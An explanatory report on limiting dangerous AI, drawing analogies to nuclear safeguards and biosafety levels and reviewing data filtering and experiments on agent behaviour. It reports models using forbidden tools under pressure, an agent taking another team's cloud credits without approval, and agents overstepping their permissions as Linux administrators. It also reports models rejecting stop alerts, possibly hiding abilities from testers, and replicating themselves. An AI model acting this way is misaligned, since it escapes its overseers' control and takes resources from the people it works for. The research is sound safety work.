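The answer is rarely zero, because measurements have errors and material sticks to pipes. Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles 8,000 kg a year and the standard error of its balance is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they raise an alarm when more than about 132 kg is missing (1.645 × 80). They would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances would help, since each would cover about 667 kg. But even if the error stayed at 1%, a thief who took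 11 kg in a month, more than one significant quantity, would have an even chance of escaping notice.

The IAEA supplements its accounting of nuclear material with seals, cameras and checks of a plant's layout. When material seems to be missing, operators measure again, search pipes and waste, and correct their estimates. In 2003, Japan reported that 206 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for after about 25 years of work at its Tokai reprocessing plant. Officials later revised the figure to 59 kg, mainly by recalculating how much had gone into waste. Such revisions are a normal way to resolve a discrepancy, but this one also shows that innocent errors can amount to several bombs' worth of material.

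The worst failures of nuclear safeguards involved undeclared facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those safeguards failed to detect. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments created the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure in a country that has adopted it, though the record is short and few countries have tested it. Inspectors did detect undeclared activities in Iran by finding uranium particles at three sites.

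### Accounting for chips

Baker argues that countries could verify rules on training large AI models by keeping accounts of specialised chips and using mechanisms in the chips to check what they do. Companies and governments hold chips for legitimate uses, as they do nuclear material, and inspecting either could expose secrets. The most advanced chips are easier to track than uranium because few companies can make them. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres.

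Baker's optimism depends on preparation. Researchers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing the data or code on them, and governments would need to start with limited inspections that they could expand. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Baker also points out that enrichment plants scatter telltale particles, while secret AI training has no obvious equivalent. If the training could be done on ordinary chips, inspectors who tracked only specialised ones would miss it.

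Accounting works for chips, as it does for plutonium, because a stocktake can show that some are missing. It doesn't work for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The compute needed to build a dangerous model also falls as algorithms improve, and Baker notes that any threshold would have to be lowered to keep up. The IAEA has never had to revise its figures for nuclear material nearly that fast.

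### Biosafety levels and laboratory escapes

Limiting the quantity of a virus does little to contain it, because viruses multiply. Laboratories therefore rely on isolation, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. American health agencies set out four biosafety levels in 1984, and many countries use similar systems.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
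| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and enclosed cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Cabinets for all work with the organism, double doors, and air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories repeatedly:

- In 1978, smallpox infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England.
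- In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people after workers failed to replace a filter.
- In 2003 and 2004, SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Taipei laboratory was at level 4. In Beijing, where staff had handled virus that they wrongly believed was inactivated, the infection spread outside the laboratory and one person died.
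- In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease reached English farms from the Pirbright research site, probably through leaking drains.

These cases show that strict physical barriers can fail through ordinary mistakes, such as a missing filter or a live sample that staff think is dead. Nobody can calculate a rate of escape from them, because there is no complete count of accidents or of the work done safely.

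After the Birmingham death, governments reduced the number of laboratories that held smallpox. Dozens had held it in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Nobody has caught smallpox since. But in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some of it was still alive. Even accurate records of official stocks don't rule out unofficial ones.

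Model weights are more like a virus than a tank of gas because one stolen copy can become thousands, and nobody can recall them all. It therefore makes sense to keep the weights of a dangerous model in very few places and protect those places well. This protects against theft but doesn't limit what the model can do when its owner connects it to the internet.

### Safety levels for AI

Anthropic borrowed the idea of biosafety levels for its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own safeguards. ASL-1 covered systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3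 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, as well as filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Other developers have published frameworks that also link dangerous abilities to safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. The scores measure the written frameworks, so actual practice could be better or worse.

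The most serious weakness for a tiered system is vague boundaries. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Public agencies assign the levels for known pathogens, so a biologist cannot move Ebola to level 2 just because a rival laboratory has. AI developers mostly write their own levels and decide which one a model has reached.

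Biologists also usually know which organism they have before they choose a laboratory for it. Developers have to train a model before they can test it, so it may already be dangerous while they are still working out its level. They can allow for this by setting a safety margin and using the stricter safeguards when in doubt, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. But Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced systems might hide dangerous abilities during testing, in which case a model could receive a lower level because it was capable enough to deceive its testers.

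## Experiments on whether models take more than they need

A model's safety level depends mainly on what it can do. Whether it will take more than its task requires also depends on its inclinations. A model that could easily move money between a company's budgets may never do so without permission, while a less capable one may try and fail. Researchers therefore test ability and inclination separately.

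### What developers ask for

Developers publish long documents describing the inclinations they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers the models on general release, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for the models behind OpenAI's products. The company's mission is to benefit humanity, but OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An agent that adopted such a broad goal as its own would have a reason to gather money and compute, while one that follows instructions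 needs only what the instructions call for. OpenAI kept this emphasis when it revised the document in October 2026, making faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task it cannot finish within the rules rather than work around them. In experiments, models break rules most often in this situation.

### Whether models can obtain resources

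Today's agents run on compute and tools that a human operator provides, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out, so an operator can stop an agent by no longer paying for it. An agent that could earn money and reliably turn it into compute would no longer depend on any one operator.

Researchers have tested for this ability since at least 2023, when OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the centre found the model ineffective at replicating autonomously and acquiring resources. The team that ran the tests later became METR, an independent evaluator.

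The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) breaks autonomous replication into smaller tasks, because a model may manage some steps long before it manages them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes the institute's results for two models of that period, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining compute, but their results varied more on other tasks. Weak steps greatly reduce the chance of completing a long chain. If replication took six steps and a model succeeded at each one 80% of the time, it would complete all six only about 26% of the time.

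That is less reassuring for accumulation limits than for replication, because an agent can exceed a cap on compute without copying itself, simply by obtaining more compute, which these models were good at.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". The rating was based on two studies: RepliBench, which suggested that models fell short of the abilities needed, and another that suggested they were getting close. It describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication, and covers only models available up to mid-2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that by May 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, could complete the whole replication process against simple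 targets, and that frontier models did so substantially more often.

### When only the forbidden tool works

To test whether models are inclined to take too much, researchers need to decide what counts as too much. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of AI agents, classes an attack on another agent as self-preservation if the attacker is trying to avoid starving, and as power-seeking if it already has plenty. Most tests of language models use a similar standard, but they define need as what the task requires instead of what the agent needs to survive.

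An early test, *MACHIAVELLI* (2023), used text-based games to see whether models would adopt immoral tactics to reach their goals. Later tests give models tools and a job to do. The largest of these, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), put 12 models through 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes models acquiring resources, copying themselves and dominating other agents.

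Each scenario gives the model two simulated tools that would both complete its task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and explain the consequences of using it. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error is not its fault. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

If the model does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure. The messages may stress a deadline, a financial loss, a shortage of computing resources or a threat to replace the model. They may also offer it more authority or suggest that nobody is checking. A model fails a scenario if it uses the tool even once.

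On average, models failed 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final failure rate, 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79.0%. The average failure rate in the self-proliferation scenarios was 52.8%. When asked, the models acknowledged in more than 99% of cases that the tool was forbidden, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the failures.

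Wording also made a large difference. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the same warning about its effects, the average failure rate rose to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This suggests that some models reacted more to alarming words than to consequences, which is worrying because a real system's most dangerous command may have an ordinary name.

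Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure greatly weakens safety training, but their main comparison mixes pressure with repetition. A model under pressure gets up to 13 rounds in which to fail, while a model without pressure gets one. GPT-4o failed 4.7% of scenarios in the first round. If it had the same chance of failing in every round, whatever the messages said, it would fail 46.5% of scenarios by the end (1 − 0.953¹³), close to the actual 46.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, repetition alone would raise the failure rate from 3.7% to about 39%, but the actual rate was 77.8%. This calculation is rough, because scenarios differ and a model remembers earlier rounds. A control with 12 neutral messages would be a better test of pressure's effect.

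One could also object that the messages are an attempt to trick the model into misbehaving. Sehwag and colleagues reply that deadlines and shortages are ordinary features of work, and that their messages follow a fixed script instead of adapting to the model's replies as an attacker would. This is fair, but ordinary work seldom involves a dozen escalating demands to use a forbidden tool. The scores are therefore better evidence of how models behave under extreme pressure than of how often they break rules in ordinary use.

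### When the honest route is open

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to measure inclination in more ordinary conditions by giving ten models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run short of cloud credits. The agent can cut the team's usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent can submit a computing job through its assigned account or through someone else's account, which has higher privileges.

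The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut. The agent finds it, along with the rules, by reading files on the machine. A program then checks what the agent changed, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment or on the agent's stated reasons.

Each task came in eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The counts in the table were calculated from the total and the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

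| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

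The rules allowed the shortcut in 18 of the 86 cases, so those runs are not violations. Excluding the two variants that allowed it, the rate is 68 out of 1,260, or 5.4%.

The two variants that permitted models to take extra resources or access are the most informative about accumulation. Models took them 17 times when doing so helped with the task and once when it didn't. We would expect this if models take more as a means to an end, and it gives little support to the idea that they hoard for its own sake. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't establish the broader thesis of instrumental convergence, because the experiment records actions and not goals.

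Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. When it was blocked in the cloud-credit task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that finance would sort out the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, as Microsoft's draft code would require.

Models also differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Each model had 168 runs, so a model with no cases could still have a true rate of about 2%, which could matter for an agent that handles thousands of jobs.

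A follow-up with the Gemini models suggests a simple remedy. In the blocked variant of the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. An approved way to report being stuck reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a reminder of the policy. The samples are small, but a company that caps an agent's budget could easily add a way for the agent to ask for more.

### Agents with the run of a machine

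In *Instrumental Choices*, the researchers planned the shortcuts in advance. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models broader freedom as administrators of a Linux computer and looked for anything they took or changed beyond what the task required. Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, such as configuring a service, and could see a list of the tasks to come. Across four sets of instructions and ten repetitions, this came to 2,800 tasks.

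Another language model judged the logs and flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rate ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The threat alone did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks with the threat and 2.0% without it.

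The judge also scored resource acquisition separately, and the average was 0.87%. GPT-5 mini scored highest, at 3.7%, although its corrected rate for all power-seeking was only 0.28%. Resource acquisition is one kind of power-seeking, so these figures are hard to reconcile, and the rates are best read as rough.

To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to gain extra privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 runs. But each run contained many actions, so this shows only that the judge detects blatant power-seeking somewhere in a run. The researchers had also tuned the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights where this was standard practice. That makes sense when looking for bad motives, but such use is excessive under least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task requires.

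Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's score seems to have come from confusion. After finishing a task, it would often start on the next one in the list before receiving instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Azarm and colleagues regard this as hallucination rather than strategy. The distinction matters to someone studying motives, but less to the owner of the computer, because limiting an agent's permissions works equally well in either case.

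The experiment also included security alerts that told the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored this as resistance to changing goals, separately from power-seeking. Claude argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as a user message, and the researchers had no way to send a system message partway through. Some suspicion is useful in an agent that strangers may try to deceive, but it means an emergency stop should cut off the agent's access directly instead of asking it to stop.

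Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Part of the difference may reflect Gemini's hallucinations, and a longer task also gives a model more chances to overstep. But these tasks stopped at 25 turns, while real agents now work for hours or days, so power-seeking may be more common in the jobs that companies assign than the overall rate suggests.

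### Motive, role-play and recognising a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make the measured rates too low. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that the model suspected a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. The model avoided the shortcut in ten of them, but in the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro took it anyway. The search would miss any suspicion that a model didn't express in the transcript.

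Suggestive prompts probably push the rates the other way. In some experiments, models reportedly sabotaged their own shutdown, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. They also consider InstrumentalEval, a 2025 test of instrumental goals, too narrow to separate such causes. Uuk and colleagues find a similar weakness in the two studies of self-preservation they reviewed. Both gave models an explicit goal in an artificial crisis, so the models may have been following instructions or playing the role the scenario seemed to suggest. Neither study tested whether models gather resources in advance.

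Role-play is harder to rule out, because a language model always produces text that fits its context. *Instrumental Choices* reduces the problem by using plain office tasks and varying one condition at a time. Threats and high stakes made almost no difference to the models' behavior, though one would expect them to if the models were only acting out a story about a power-hungry machine. Blocking the official route made a large difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that role-play may still be a deep feature of how models work. If so, an agent could play the same part in real use, and taking a company's credits would do the same harm whether or not the agent was role-playing.

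More realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to create fully realistic conditions for the most dangerous behaviours, since doing so could cause the harm they want to prevent. Real incidents can supply some of the missing evidence, although nobody controls the conditions in which they occur.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine ability and inclination in one measure by multiplying a model's scores for misaligned motive (which includes power-seeking), harmful capability and skill at evading monitoring. Across 13 models, the combined score correlated strongly with how often a model misbehaved undetected in 400 simulated cases (r = 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was weaker (0.57) when they compared individual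 models in individual scenarios. The prompts in their published examples push the model towards the harmful behaviour, so the failure rates partly measure obedience to the prompt.

Capability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite a similar capability score. Sehwag and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its willingness to use forbidden tools. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Alibaba's Qwen models raised both their capability and their scores for misaligned motive. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more restrained.

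Multiplying the scores is a modelling choice. The product is zero if any one of the three factors is zero, which illustrates why a limit can help even when nobody can measure motive reliably.

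## Experiments on withholding data from models

Developers who cannot measure a model's motives can limit what it knows. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, restrict what the model looks up while it works, and limit what it remembers from one task to the next. A model that has never learned how to do something dangerous has a built-in safeguard, as long as it can't work out the missing knowledge or get it elsewhere. Most experiments have used biology, because developers fear that models could help people make biological weapons.

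### Filtering text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without text on dual-use biology, meaning biology that can be used for both medicine and weapons.

The full filter has two stages:

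1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The two main filtered models relied mostly on the cruder first stage of filtering, a blocklist. For the first 500 billion tokens, every document that the blocklist caught was removed for both models, or 8.4% of the total. One model also used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught, but only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of removing a lot of biology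 than about the effects of removing only the dangerous part.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

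The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version, and scored below the unfiltered model but above chance on the multiple-choice version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology. But none of the models was very capable, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test.

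### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

Developers can instead use unlearning to suppress knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method. Circuit breaking trains the model so that dangerous text produces scrambled activity inside the network, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. The two approaches did about equally well until somebody tampered with the model.

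Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Earlier safeguards of this kind had failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which taught the models no relevant biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

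The likely reason is that later training tends to leave the original knowledge in the model and only suppress its use, which takes little effort to reverse. A filtered model has to learn the missing facts, so anyone who wants to add them needs the right data.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Good data may cost far more, since the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. Filtering is therefore a much stronger safeguard when the missing data is hard to find.

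Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when a model was given the dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, so they could use dangerous information they had never learned, while models with circuit breaking had trouble using the passage. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

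The team also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they got better at guessing what a biology answer looks like.

Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep the full version for trusted users.

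### What developers have done

Anthropic tested filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this lowered the model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The paper calls this a 33% reduction because random guessing would score 25%, and the model's margin above that fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer, it could answer about 12% of the questions without the filter and 8% with it, so the effect was real but small, on a model that could answer few of the questions to begin with.

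Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier for choosing which documents to filter out. A large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate on test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without a filter. They suggest that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real ones. They left testing resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

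OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model, but outsiders can rarely check such claims. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big laboratories are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed tokens related to medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This made learning medicine 7,000 times less compute-efficient for a model with 1.8 billion parameters, while preserving related abilities.

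### Viruses missing from biological models

Evo 2, an open-weight model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA instead of text. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model was poor at predicting the DNA of such viruses, that its scores had no correlation with how well human-virus proteins work, and that its attempts to generate those proteins were close to random. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, researchers still used the model to design working bacteriophages, viruses that attack bacteria and could help treat antibiotic-resistant infections.

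Later studies found that further training can narrow the gap. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, partly restored Evo 2's ability to make predictions about human viruses. On one task the model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that part of the gap closed quickly and that the model had contained some relevant information all along. They add that the model's predictions remain too weak for reliable misuse, with a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory results.

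Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, because nobody had trained one. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of smaller protein models, with and without viral data, at five sizes. They measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results. Between the smallest model (8 million parameters) and the largest (3 billion), the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. The filter therefore had a larger effect on larger models and did little harm to predictions for other proteins.

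The filtering was also cheap to undo. Training the largest model on the missing data restored its average performance for less than $80, using about 0.4% of its original training compute. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The $80 doesn't include the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

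These tests measure how well models predict things about viruses, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm. Fine-tuning takes some skill, which has limited who could do it, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can now help with it. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the data is public and the weights are open.

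### Knowledge that is hard to separate

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents and that a model can't easily infer from the rest. Virus data partly fits this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the model mostly became worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. But further training on permitted data alone recovered some of the lost ability, and Wei and colleagues found that what Evo 2 learned about some viruses carried over to related ones.

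More capable models may be better at filling such gaps. A model that can carry out research could deduce a missing fact from general chemistry and biology. Maiwald and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, found that filtering had more effect on larger models, which is some evidence against this worry. But the models in these experiments were far smaller than today's leading ones and were not trying to reason their way to an answer.

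Skills are harder than facts to filter out of training data. A model learns to find security flaws partly by learning to write and correct ordinary code, so there is no separate set of dangerous documents to remove. The same is true of most abilities an agent would need to gather resources. Opening an account and renting a server are routine office tasks, and an agent whose training data excluded them would be unable to do much of its job.

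Filtering also seems unsuited to changing a model's inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers removed toxic text from the training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory method but not to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Chen and colleagues nevertheless suggest, without having tested the idea, removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or cheat in training. This might make models less able, and perhaps less inclined, to do such things.

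### Biosecurity Data Levels

If public data can undo a filter, one response is to control the data itself. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
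|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, with secure computing |
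| 4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from virus families that could cause human pandemics | Advance screening, with secure computing |

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to laboratories with government grants and to private companies, which many existing American research rules do not cover.

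The controls would apply only to new data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. The proposal therefore wouldn't have prevented the cheap recovery in the protein experiments, which used public sequences. Its value depends on whether models need new laboratory measurements of what viruses do to gain dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they generally do, but acknowledge that some models predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough from existing sequences, the levels will need revision. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because data crosses borders easily.

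### What researchers lose

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates that the proposal would restrict only about 1% of biological data. But that share includes much of the data needed to study dangerous viruses and develop vaccines against them. Experience with human genetic data suggests that delays could be serious. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to decide on requests and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary. The proposal therefore includes deadlines and appeals.

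*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how such rules would have worked at the start of that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This exemption would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but the first scientists to study an unfamiliar virus might still have to apply for access to data on its relatives.

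Filtering also makes models less useful to virologists. Some build their own instead, such as *Protein Set Transformer*, whose developers judged its risk to be low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect people. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes keeping capable models but restricting who may use them. This would let approved virologists use a model trained on viral data, but it works only if the developer keeps the weights private.

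### What an agent looks up and remembers

A model trained on filtered data can still read the removed material if it has a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this adds little risk when a person could run the same search without the model. That argument is weaker for an agent working alone, since the agent searches and then acts on what it finds.

Persistent memory has a similar effect, because software saves notes from one task and adds them to the model's context in later ones. The test with supplied passages suggests that a filtered model could use dangerous information in such notes just as well as information from a search. Memory also lets an agent collect pieces of information over many tasks and combine them.

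A cap on memory size does little to limit how much sensitive information an agent holds, because the most sensitive information is often short. Ten megabytes can hold about 300,000 passwords of 32 characters. A retention limit, which deletes notes after a fixed time, is more useful. An agent that saves 200 new customer records a day would hold at most 6,000 with a 30-day limit, compared with 73,000 after a year without one. A thief who copies the memory once would then get at most 6,000 records, though one who keeps secret access for a year would still get all 73,000.

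Deletion also has to reach every copy. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows*, a guide for scientists who use AI on large computers, warns that logs, intermediate files and trained models may all contain sensitive information. An attacker can sometimes tell from a trained model whether a particular person's record was in its training data. The law can also override a retention limit. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

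In a trusted research environment, such as OpenSAFELY in England, approved researchers can use private medical records without collecting them. They submit code that runs where the records are held, and receive only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues want the same arrangement for the most dangerous pathogen data, with a ban on exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material. Such environments already work for health statistics, but training large models in them would need much more computing power.

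An agent could use company records in the same way, by asking questions and receiving totals. Whoever checks the answers would have to consider them together, because totals that are harmless separately can reveal a private fact when combined. If ten employees earn $700,000 in total and the nine other than the director earn $560,000, the director earns $140,000. Some jobs can't be done with totals. An assistant that answers a person's email has to read the messages, so the practical limits are on how many it can open and how long it can keep them.

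## What has happened to limits on deployed agents

A company that lets an agent answer email has to decide how many messages it may open, and it faces a similar decision about every database, account and machine the agent uses. Engineers often approach these decisions by estimating

risk = likelihood of a failure × damage the failure could do.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of 10,000, and each such mistake destroys $1 million worth of work. The expected loss is $100 a task. If the company restricts the agent's access so that the worst mistake costs $5,000, the expected loss falls to 50 cents. The restriction also protects the company if it has underestimated the failure rate. If the true rate is 20 times higher, the expected loss is $2,000 a task without the restriction and $10 with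 it.

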